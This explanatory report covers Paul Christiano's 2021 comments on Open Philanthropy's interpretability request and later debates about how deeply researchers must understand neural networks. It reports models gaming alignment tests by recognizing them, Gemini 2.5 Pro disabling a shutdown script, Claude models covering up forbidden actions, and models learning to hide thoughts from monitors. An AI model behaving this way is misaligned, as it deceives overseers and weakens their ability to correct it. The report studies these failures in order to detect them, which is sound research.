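# Paul Christiano's 2021 comments on Open Philanthropy's interpretability request for proposals

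## The request for proposals and Christiano's answer

In early November 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posted a short essay, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. He was replying to a request for proposals (RFP) in which Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, offered to fund research on AI alignment, including research into what goes on inside neural networks. His comments concerned mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer a trained neural network into algorithms a person can understand. Christiano thought the most exciting work in this field was the extremely detailed study of very small parts of a network, and he saw understanding a whole network as a long-term goal.

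### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the results. In the networks discussed here it then passes on the total if that is positive and zero if it is not. For a neuron with inputs a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, that comes to:

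activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A positive weight means the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means it inhibits it. Training sets these weights by adjusting them slightly, over a great many examples, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing.

Much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill, the online journal that published this work, called a large number but one that a group effort could tackle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers found by examining those neurons and their connections one at a time. Their best-known example is a family of curve detectors in one of the network's early layers. Each of these neurons fires when the image contains a curve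 with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. As the image is rotated, the neuron gradually stops firing and the one tuned to the next angle starts. Together, the neurons in the family detect curves at every orientation.

The weights show how the network does this. The curve detectors draw mainly on cruder curve and line detectors in the previous layer. An early curve detector connects to a full curve detector through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two neurons prefer the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are small and negative or zero. The later neuron therefore activates more strongly when the earlier one detects pieces of curve with the right orientation along that arc. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve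 bending the wrong way reduces the later neuron's activation.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a given angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out a computation. The early detectors, the full detectors and the grids of weights joining them make up a circuit.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. One likely reason they exist is that they let the network use fewer neurons. For example, InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector in one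 layer and then spreads the car feature across neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two seldom appear in the same picture.

### A program without source code

Researchers in this field often compare a trained network to a compiled computer program. A programmer writes source code, with named variables and comments, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that a processor can run but that people struggle to read. In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues likened a network's weights to those compiled instructions. Olah extended the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), where the network's architecture corresponds to the processor and its neurons, or combinations of neurons, correspond to the program's variables. The problem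 arises because a neural network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code. As Olah put it in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, training goes straight from an objective to a set of parameters (the weights and constants).

Olah argues for reading a network's weights, rather than just running it and watching, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. The number of different images a classifier could receive grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The weights are a finite description of what the network does on every input. Reverse engineers likewise work out what an unfamiliar program does from its code, without trying every input. To do so they have to know what the variables stand for, since a line like y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y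 are. For the same reason, researchers have put so much effort into working out what individual neurons respond to, and polysemantic neurons make that work harder.

### The terms and aims of the request

Olah, *Zoom In*'s lead author, also wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's request. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who were running the request, posted his text on the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2021 as *Interpretability* (Olah, 2021). They said they posted it themselves because they did not want to commit him to answering comments.

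Interpretability was one of four research directions. The others were measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making AI systems truthful and honest. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), anyone could apply, inside or outside a university, for up to $1 million over up to two years, and the deadline, after a week's extension, was 17 January 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates the resulting awards to April 2022. They came to roughly $16 million across all four directions, and the interpretability recipients included David Bau at Northeastern University and Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto. (The grantmaker has since changed its name, and has been Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)

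Olah's case for funding interpretability research starts from a distinction between known and unknown safety problems. Developers can anticipate a known problem, or see it in a model's behavior, so they can test for it and train it away. Olah worried about problems nobody thinks to test for. In ordinary software, engineers catch many of those by reading the code, and he hoped auditors could one day do the same with neural networks. The extreme case of an unknown problem is a model that deliberately behaves well during training and pursues other goals once it can tell training is over.

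Olah had some evidence that inspecting a model can reveal things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers who examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had found neurons related to religion, age, mental health, pregnancy and other sensitive attributes, at a time when most work on bias looked only at a few categories such as race and gender. They could also see what some of these neurons did. For example, one related to LGBT status raised the probability of the phrase "I feel accepted." These findings don't show that an inspection would catch deliberate deception, and Olah offered them only as a proof of concept.

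Olah set applicants six requirements. The research had to connect a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand, and the method had to work on standard, widely used networks. The method also had to be able to find algorithms that the researcher did not expect, which rules out approaches that start from a fixed list of things to look for. The requirement that matters most for Christiano's reply was a preference for rigorous understanding of a narrow aspect of a model over looser understanding of entire models.

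Under the remaining two requirements, a method needed a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding of networks and had to be able to reach it given enough human effort. A technique that explained a single neuron perfectly would not have qualified if the work doubled with every neuron added. Although Olah was asking for narrow work, he also made scaling up a research direction of its own and described proposals on larger models as "of particular interest."

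### Three meanings of full understanding

Olah proposed the aspirational goal of fully reverse engineering one modern network, such as an image classifier or a language model. He offered three possible definitions of this goal, since it is not obvious what would count as achieving it.

One is a proof by induction. The researcher starts with a theory of what every neuron detects and checks the theories layer by layer, assuming that those for one layer are right and showing that the weights leading out of it compute what the theories for the next layer predict. For curve detectors, this means assuming that certain earlier neurons detect short curves and lines, and showing that the weights combine them into a detector of longer curves. If every step holds, from the pixels to the final answer, the whole account holds. Olah noted that the same procedure could then check some kinds of safety claims.

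Another definition requires a theory that accounts for every parameter. Olah's example is the connection in InceptionV1 between a wheel detector and a car detector. Its weights must be positive at the bottom of the grid and not elsewhere, because cars have their wheels at the bottom. Ideally, such a theory would also predict weights the researcher has not yet seen, or the effects of changing weights. Olah admitted that it is hard to develop a theory without looking at the weights, and that the effects of an edit are often hard to foresee even for someone who understands the part being changed.

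The last definition is reconstruction, in which the researcher writes the weights by hand from a theory of how the network works, without consulting the original. Its practical advantage over the other two is that it produces a working network. Anyone can run this network next to the original and compare their scores, whereas an explanation of a weight may persuade one reader and not another.

All three definitions apply to parts of a network as well as whole networks, and Olah thought researchers had roughly met all three for the curve circuits. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built an artificial version of the curve detectors from scratch, and Christiano relies heavily on that experiment in his post.

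Researchers had made little progress beyond the curves. "At the moment, no one fully understands any non-trivial neural network," Olah wrote. InceptionV1 came closest by a wide margin. Researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of its neurons, or roughly 3,000 of 10,000, but that figure does not measure how much of the network's accuracy they could explain. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered was the curve circuit, with about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions, millions of times as many. Olah hoped that regularities would narrow the gap. For instance, the curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, so a researcher who understands one mostly understands the rest. He estimated that symmetries like this can simplify early vision circuits by as much as a factor of 50, but he did not know whether language models contained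 anything comparable.

### Christiano's position

Christiano was an alignment researcher with an outside interest in interpretability. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director. That year he also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), and he sits on its Safety and Security Committee.

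He opened the 2021 post by calling it "off-the-cuff thoughts" and saying he was "not at all an expert in this area." Further down, he added that he had almost no first-hand experience of interpretability work. This inexperience is a reason for caution about his predictions of what will be easy or hard, and he himself deferred to Olah's experience on how much one can learn from very small models. It matters less for his view of what interpretability is for, since alignment was his own field. He has also since closed this gap in experience. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he describes the center's agenda as finding mechanistic explanations for what neural networks do and using them to detect and correct misalignment, which is closely related to the research he was commenting on as an outsider in 2021.

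Christiano wrote that he "basically totally" agreed with the request, and that if anything he would "lean slightly further" than Olah towards extremely detailed understanding of a tiny part of a network. He worried about powerful AI deliberately doing something destructive that nobody wanted, and thought that a reasonably complete account of a model's thinking would probably keep this from coming as a surprise. He saw the field's problem as a shortage of cases where anyone understood anything well, rather than a surplus of good methods that failed on big models. Olah had asked applicants for a plausible route to larger networks, but Christiano thought people should mostly not worry about scale for the time being. He called full understanding of a network "a good aspirational goal," and thought the main obstacle was the lack of deep understanding of small pieces.

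He also thought deep understanding should mean that a researcher can replace a piece of a network with something they wrote themselves and have the network perform as well as before. This is close to Olah's third definition, but it applies to one part at a time and is judged by the network's performance. The rest of this report calls it the replacement test.

Olah and Christiano used the word "ambitious" for different goals. Olah's "even more ambitious goal," beyond fully understanding one network, was a general method that would work on networks of any size. Christiano used the word for a hand-written circuit that does its job at least as well as the original. The existing hand-written circuit had recovered only about half of the lost performance. Christiano's goal concerns depth and standard of proof, so someone could meet it on a single curve detector while knowing almost nothing about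 the rest of InceptionV1. Plausible labels for all 10,000 neurons would not meet it if the researcher still couldn't replace any of them.

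## How understanding a network could prevent deliberate harm

Christiano worried about a powerful AI system doing harm on purpose. This is harder to catch in testing than a mistake, because a model that intends harm and knows that people are checking has a reason to behave well until they stop. By contrast, a model that gives dangerous medical advice because it has its facts wrong will probably do the same in testing, where developers can catch it.

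### The warning

Suppose two models pass every test their developers give them. One has the aims its developers intended, and the other behaves well because it can tell that people are watching. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano argued that a reasonably complete account of a model's thinking would reveal the difference. It would show that the second model's good behavior depends on people watching, and that the model is able and inclined to cause harm once it is in use.

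The argument assumes that a plan to misbehave leaves recognizable traces in the network's activations, and that the researcher's explanation of the network covers the parts where those traces occur. Even then, the result is only a warning that somebody has to act on, and Christiano wrote that this "may or may not be enough for us to get our act together."

Christiano expected even a partial understanding of a network to help settle disputes about how models generalize, or behave in situations unlike their training. For example, a model trained to admit its mistakes may have learned to be honest, or to make the admissions that reviewers like to see. The difference matters when nobody can check the model's answers. Researchers who could see what drives those answers would have some evidence about which it had learned, even if they didn't understand most of the network.

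Partly understanding a model is more useful for detecting danger than for showing that the model is safe. Finding one deceptive plan is enough to justify an alarm, but to declare a model safe, researchers need some reason to think that the parts they haven't examined contain nothing that matters. This distinction explains much of the later disagreement about how deep the understanding has to go, although Christiano's post doesn't draw it.

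### Uses in training, and hidden thoughts

Interpretability is also part of many proposals for training safe models, and Christiano listed a few. Developers could use it to find cases where a model would behave badly, which is hard to do by trying random inputs. They could use it to make sure that a model never develops deceptive intent. It could also reveal what a model has learned about the world, which would help people judge its work. For example, a reviewer may approve code without noticing a security flaw that the model has detected. If the reviewer could read that information from the network, they wouldn't have to rely on the model to report it. Christiano didn't know which of these proposals would work, but he thought interpretability mattered partly because it kept coming up in them.

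Some of these uses put what Christiano called "strain" on the method. Suppose developers have a detector for deceptive thoughts and add a penalty to the loss whenever it fires. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, will favor any change that stops the detector from firing. The model might stop having the thoughts, or it might keep having them in a form that the detector misses. The penalty falls by the same amount in both cases. Christiano wrote that gradient descent "will find a way to hide those thoughts," and he didn't know whether any interpretability technique would ever be strong enough to withstand this.

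OpenAI has since seen something similar in models' written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The company found that penalizing bad thoughts in this text teaches models to hide them (cited in Henry, 2026, *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*). Still, Christiano's "will" was probably too strong. When researchers trained language models against lie detectors, the models became more honest under some conditions, including when the detector caught most lies, and more evasive under others.

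Christiano thought interpretability was "incredibly useful anyway." Developers can keep a method out of training and use it only for inspection, so that it still works as a warning. This takes some discipline, because a company that sees a warning will want to fix the problem. If it keeps retraining the model until the warning stops, it is training against the method, even though the method isn't part of the loss.

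He also thought that many uses of interpretability in training would put less pressure on a model to hide its thoughts. For example, researchers can use interpretability to find an input that makes the model misbehave, then correct the behavior without penalizing the thoughts behind it.

A model might learn to hide its thinking without any such training. Christiano accepted this but suspected that it would be extremely hard, and that careful observers would probably see the model learning to do it. He gave no evidence for this, and of his replies it would be the most dangerous to get wrong, because a company that relied on it would treat a lack of warnings from its detectors as a good sign. Last, he replied that even if the most powerful systems could disguise their thoughts, researchers would learn a huge amount from weaker ones. How much they would learn depends on how closely the powerful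 systems resemble the weak ones.

### How much understanding a warning takes

Christiano hoped to get his warning from a reasonably complete account of a model, yet he recommended studying tiny parts of one. A rough understanding of the whole model might provide the warning sooner. By 2025 Open Philanthropy, whose earlier request had prompted his post, was leaning toward that approach. *TAIS RFP* (2025), its request for technical AI safety research, listed 21 areas and starred its favorites. One starred area was applying white-box techniques, which use a model's weights and activations, on the grounds that "partial understanding can still aid in reducing risk."

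Applicants in this area had to compare their white-box method with the best black-box alternative, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The request cited an experiment by Durmus and colleagues in which adjusting a model's internal features reduced bias no better than careful prompting did. Open Philanthropy also predicted that current interpretability techniques would fail at many of the tasks listed in the request because they didn't capture what the model was doing faithfully enough. It welcomed research into why. Work on monitoring activations, finding features and fully reverse engineering small models was still eligible but not starred. In 2021, Olah had asked every applicant for a plausible path to full understanding.

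Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team went further on 1 December 2025, when it announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the decision. Its main example comes from Anthropic and closely resembles the failure Christiano feared. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

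A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector, a direction in the network's activations that roughly corresponds to an idea, in this case the idea of being in a test. When the team subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model.

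This is good evidence for Christiano's claim that partial understanding can clarify how a model will behave when nobody is watching. It also counts against his emphasis on depth, since Lindsey's team got this result without anything like the detailed account of a circuit that he wanted. But the team had a suspicious test score to explain and a specific idea to look for. The method would have helped less with a problem nobody suspected, the kind that worried Olah. Nanda and colleagues also point out that a vector like this one could contain ideas related to misbehavior and so cause the behavior it seems to reveal, although they don't believe that happened here.

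The team also changed direction because models had started to show behavior worth investigating, such as scheming and gaming their reward, so researchers no longer had to wait for realistic test cases. It was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few recognizable features. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the original activations. The team improved the reconstructions, but it couldn't say how accurate they had to be or what greater accuracy would allow anyone to do.

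The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders did help find things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The team now recommends testing any new insight on a task with a measurable result, and trying simple methods first.

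Sometimes the simple method doesn't involve looking inside the network. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of math problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Someone who saw only the behavior could easily have mistaken it for a wish to survive.

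Nanda and colleagues answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are just giving up. They admit they have abandoned complete reverse engineering but say they feel great about their actual goal, which is for very capable AI to go well. They want work that is useful within about ten years, and especially value work that is useful within two to five. They don't think ambitious research should stop, and see it as one bet among several.

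This relies on their guess that a network has some legible structure that accounts for the main features of its behavior, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also contribute to its performance. They are willing to leave the tail unexplained, which is sensible if deceptive plans belong to the legible part. But if a plan could depend on the messy part, an auditor who understood all the legible structure might still miss it. Nobody has shown which of these is true.

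### The defense of ambition

Four days later, Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, published a reply of sorts, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Speaking for himself and not for his team, he defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. His first reason, which is close to Christiano's, is that some hypotheses about a model, such as that it is scheming and that it is not, are hard to tell apart by its behavior. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message provides a little information, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger lets the programmer inspect the program's state directly, which often shows that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

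His second reason is that very capable AI will probably look quite different from today's models. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Those who know only that it works are like someone who fixes broken software by switching settings on and off. Gao thinks that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough. He thinks the ambitious work is making progress, citing his team's sparse circuits (small circuits in models trained to have few connections) and the existence of demanding measures of success. He concedes that full understanding might not be possible.

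One commenter on the post argued that full understanding is "an unattainable goal" if it means that a particular person can answer any question about an AI system. The world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Even if the person could look things up, to be certain of any answer they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system makes it wrong.

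Gao's side could accept answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but thought real networks make it hard. In some networks, when a researcher switches off one part, other parts compensate, which muddles the result of the experiment. The commenter also wondered why anyone would call this more modest goal ambitious, but still wanted the research to continue, and thought much of it more likely than pragmatic work to apply to future systems.

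The objection applies only partly to Christiano's position. He never expected one person to hold a whole network in mind, and he predicted that many neurons would be "complicated messes" that a human could understand only one aspect at a time. Researchers who find a deceptive plan can also give a warning without being certain or knowing what every other part of the network does. But the point about hidden structure is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use interpretability to show that a model is safe. A perfect account of one small circuit reveals very little about the rest of the network, and even a reasonably complete account of the network leaves something out.

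Another commenter connected the dispute to the problem of hidden thoughts. Any technique that finds a sign of misbehavior gives developers something to optimize against, which encourages models to hide the sign. Developers can slow this by using the sign to choose between training methods instead of training on it directly, but they can't stop it. The commenter hoped that deeper understanding would let developers find and correct the cause of the misbehavior, and would be harder to fool. This may be the best argument for the depth of understanding Christiano wanted, because a rough signal is most useful before anyone starts optimizing against it. The commenter also allowed a promising approach more time than DeepMind did. It should be able to produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI.

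The DeepMind team's pessimism about reverse engineering may be wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who worked on the curve circuits and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can already understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, full understanding is closer than DeepMind assumed, although researchers who understand most individual neurons would still have to work out what they do together.

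### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully, but on 3 December 2026 it announced new priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalize. The team shifted partly because AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

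The team was also worried that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that methods for monitoring activations have become more urgent. Christiano's guess that hiding is hard could still be right, because he was talking about thoughts inside the network, and reasoning that a model keeps out of its text still has to take place in its activations.

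One of the team's newer tools shows that even partial understanding of a model can be useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's activations in plain English, and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

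Christiano had this sort of warning in mind, but the method that produced it doesn't explain how the model arrived at its belief. The training doesn't explicitly reward the descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. A good reconstruction wouldn't pass Christiano's replacement test either, because it comes from another large network that nobody fully understands.

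Christiano's research at the Alignment Research Center has stayed closer to the ambitious side. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." Later that month, Patel interviewed him about the prospects for alignment. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

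## Why start with small parts and leave scale for later

Christiano advised researchers to study tiny parts of a network because he thought a lack of good understanding was holding the field back. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, he wrote that "we almost never have a good understanding of what's going on." If researchers had good methods that were impractical on large networks, they ought to work on making those methods more efficient, but efficiency doesn't help if a method doesn't produce understanding.

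### Four reasons to put off scaling

Christiano admitted that this was partly an aesthetic judgment, but he also gave four reasons for it. One was that even if nobody finds a better method than having a person examine neurons and weights one by one, there is "a very good chance" that machines could eventually carry out the same steps cheaply enough for the largest models.

How much effort this would take depends on how the work grows with the size of the network. If each of N neurons takes a fixed amount of work c, the whole network takes cN, so a network with a thousand times as many neurons takes a thousand times the work. Computers can handle that kind of growth. But if researchers have to examine every one of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, the same increase in size means about a million times the work. Christiano's argument depends on the work growing roughly in proportion to the number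 of neurons, although he also expected that a neuron would often make sense only "in the context of a bunch of other neurons."

Christiano also expected researchers to get better at taking circuits apart each time they did it, and to learn something about how networks are organized in general. He thought there was a good chance that people who could do this well could also write an algorithm to do it at scale.

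His third reason was that the field had barely started. It had "very few examples of deeply understanding anything other than low-level vision," and researchers could go a lot further even on those. He would suggest focusing on scale if researchers understood many small circuits and the work still wasn't getting any easier or teaching them anything general.

Finally, he doubted that a lack of computing power was the obstacle. If it were, interpretability would be one of the easiest parts of machine learning to work on, and he would expect extremely rapid progress. He offered this only as a general intuition, but it fits Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders, where the team couldn't say how better reconstructions would be useful.

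### Small models and large ones

Unlike Olah, Christiano expected small models to be easier to take apart. Christiano's post calls Olah's conjecture the "Valley of Confused Abstractions." *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote after long discussions with Olah, explains it. On this view, the simplest models, such as a linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat more capable models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and fall back on confused ones. Even more capable models have room for the proper concepts, so they are easier to read again. Olah guessed that models would keep getting easier to read until about human-level performance, after which they would move on to concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people.

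If Olah is right, a researcher who picks a modest model to make interpretation easier may end up with one of the hardest to interpret. His evidence included InceptionV1, which he found easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. But AlexNet has several times as many parameters as InceptionV1, so the example is better evidence that more capable models are easier to interpret than that larger ones are.

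Christiano was "intuitively a bit skeptical" and worried about projects moving to larger models too early, because the most interpretable parts of a model get easier to understand as it grows while the least interpretable parts get harder. He thought the hard parts were in some sense the ones researchers should aim to understand. Researchers who judged their progress by their best examples could see steady improvement while the parts of a model where something might be hidden became harder to understand. He conceded that researchers might learn little from the very smallest models. A project on a network that recognizes handwritten digits could end up being about what it means to "understand" a linear regression.

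Newer evidence on vision models favors Christiano. Cammarata trained modernized versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller models had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. He attributes the confusing late layers of the original InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. A better architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. These results don't settle Christiano's worry about the hardest parts, since a network can be mostly legible while the rest becomes harder to understand.

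Christiano was somewhat more excited about large language models than about vision models, because he thought their problems were more likely to resemble the long-term problem. He expected the same basic approach to work on language models, but adapting it would be tricky. He therefore suggested newcomers might do better to stay close to the existing work on vision, where he expected the core difficulties to be very similar.

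### Neurons with no simple story

Christiano didn't expect every neuron to have a simple meaning. He compared neurons to transistors in a computer. The same transistor may switch on and off while the computer plays music and while it adds up a budget. Calling it polysemantic (having several unrelated meanings) would be misleading, because it doesn't stand for anything. Christiano thought neurons in powerful systems would often be like this, so he was skeptical of treating polysemantic neurons as something to avoid. He admitted that the same intuition would have led him to expect messier neurons in existing models than researchers had found, and that things might stay simple for longer than he had thought.

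People can understand computers because engineers build logic gates out of transistors and programs out of simpler operations, and can check each level without thinking about all the others. Christiano hoped neural networks might be understood in a similar way. Even if no single neuron had a simple explanation, researchers could try to write an algorithm that they fully understood and that achieved the same loss as the network. He thought the prospects for this were closely tied to factored cognition, the idea that people can build arbitrarily complex thinking out of small steps they can follow. If some of a network's abilities don't break down into such steps, there may be no understandable algorithm that matches its loss.

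Christiano wrote that failure would have a "consolation prize." Research on factored cognition lacked good test cases, in which an AI system understands something important in a way that people can't, and a circuit that nobody managed to rewrite might be one. A commenter on the post suggested a network that distinguishes neurons in electron microscope images by the neurotransmitters they use, which human experts didn't know how to do. Its developers suspected that it used subtle differences in the size and shape of vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold neurotransmitters. If so, it is a weak example, since people could presumably follow the reasoning once someone pointed out the clue.

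### Sparse circuits and circuit tracing

Some of the best evidence that the work can get easier comes from OpenAI researchers who changed the networks themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, while forcing most of their weights to zero. The models resembled GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to the newsletter *OpenAI looks inside neural networks*. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still perform it. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those pruned from ordinary, dense models with a similar loss.

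OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit that closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. Early neurons detect the opening mark and register whether it is single or double. An attention step, which copies information from earlier in the text, then finds that mark and carries its type forward, and the model predicts the matching mark. The researchers also tested whether the model needed such circuits. When they ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

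In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these results with a well-known circuit from 2022. That circuit used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain a simple behavior in an ordinary language model, and it left the neurons unexplained. The sparse models handle behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and Gao thinks a person can often fully understand one of their circuits in a day.

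This is progress of the kind Christiano predicted, but on networks that researchers had designed to be readable. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, and that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are generally much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is more encouraging about the rest of the network. It found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained, unlike in dense ones.

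To reach existing models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one and connect them with "bridges," which translate activations between the two. The forum post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still calls the project "a very ambitious bet," with a long way to go before anyone fully understands the complex behavior of OpenAI's most powerful models. Gao, whose plan is close to Christiano's, thinks researchers could get to an interpretable GPT-1, the smaller predecessor of GPT-2, and that studying it would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, the method can be useful even if it never works on a frontier model.

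Anthropic's circuit tracing, from 2025, starts with large models instead. Researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original's layers of neurons using features that are easier to read, then trace how those features affect one another. Gao describes this as giving up some rigor in exchange for scale. The result explains the imitation, so it may be wrong about the original wherever the two work differently.

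One way to test a faster method is to try it on a circuit that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trained transcoders on a small version of GPT-2 and studied how the model compares numbers, because others had already worked out that circuit in detail. Slow work on small circuits therefore has a use that Christiano didn't mention, which is to provide the known answers that these tests need.

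### Goodfire's cleaner neurons

The boldest claim that interpretability is getting easier comes from Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread their best evidence that neurons are hopelessly tangled. He now says later layers of InceptionV1 don't recover the car feature from the dog neurons after all. He also thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute.

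Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron's meaning extending step by step. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy," and then "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Neurons in newer language models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. He adds that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

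Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers switched off the 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons that had the weakest activations. The loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that researchers can mostly ignore a neuron's weak activations and study the strong ones, where its behavior is easier to describe.

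*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on 28 November, is the most direct challenge to the sparsity result. The 92.2% figure leaves out the model's shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that Goodfire left untouched. With those neurons counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. A fairer method, which ranked all the neurons together, lowered this to 12% for the same rise in loss, so Goodfire's basic finding still holds for this model.

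Scale is more of a problem. The critics tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Automated labeling could probably keep up with a twentyfold increase, but a person trying to follow a single prediction would have far more to read, even if they knew what each neuron does.

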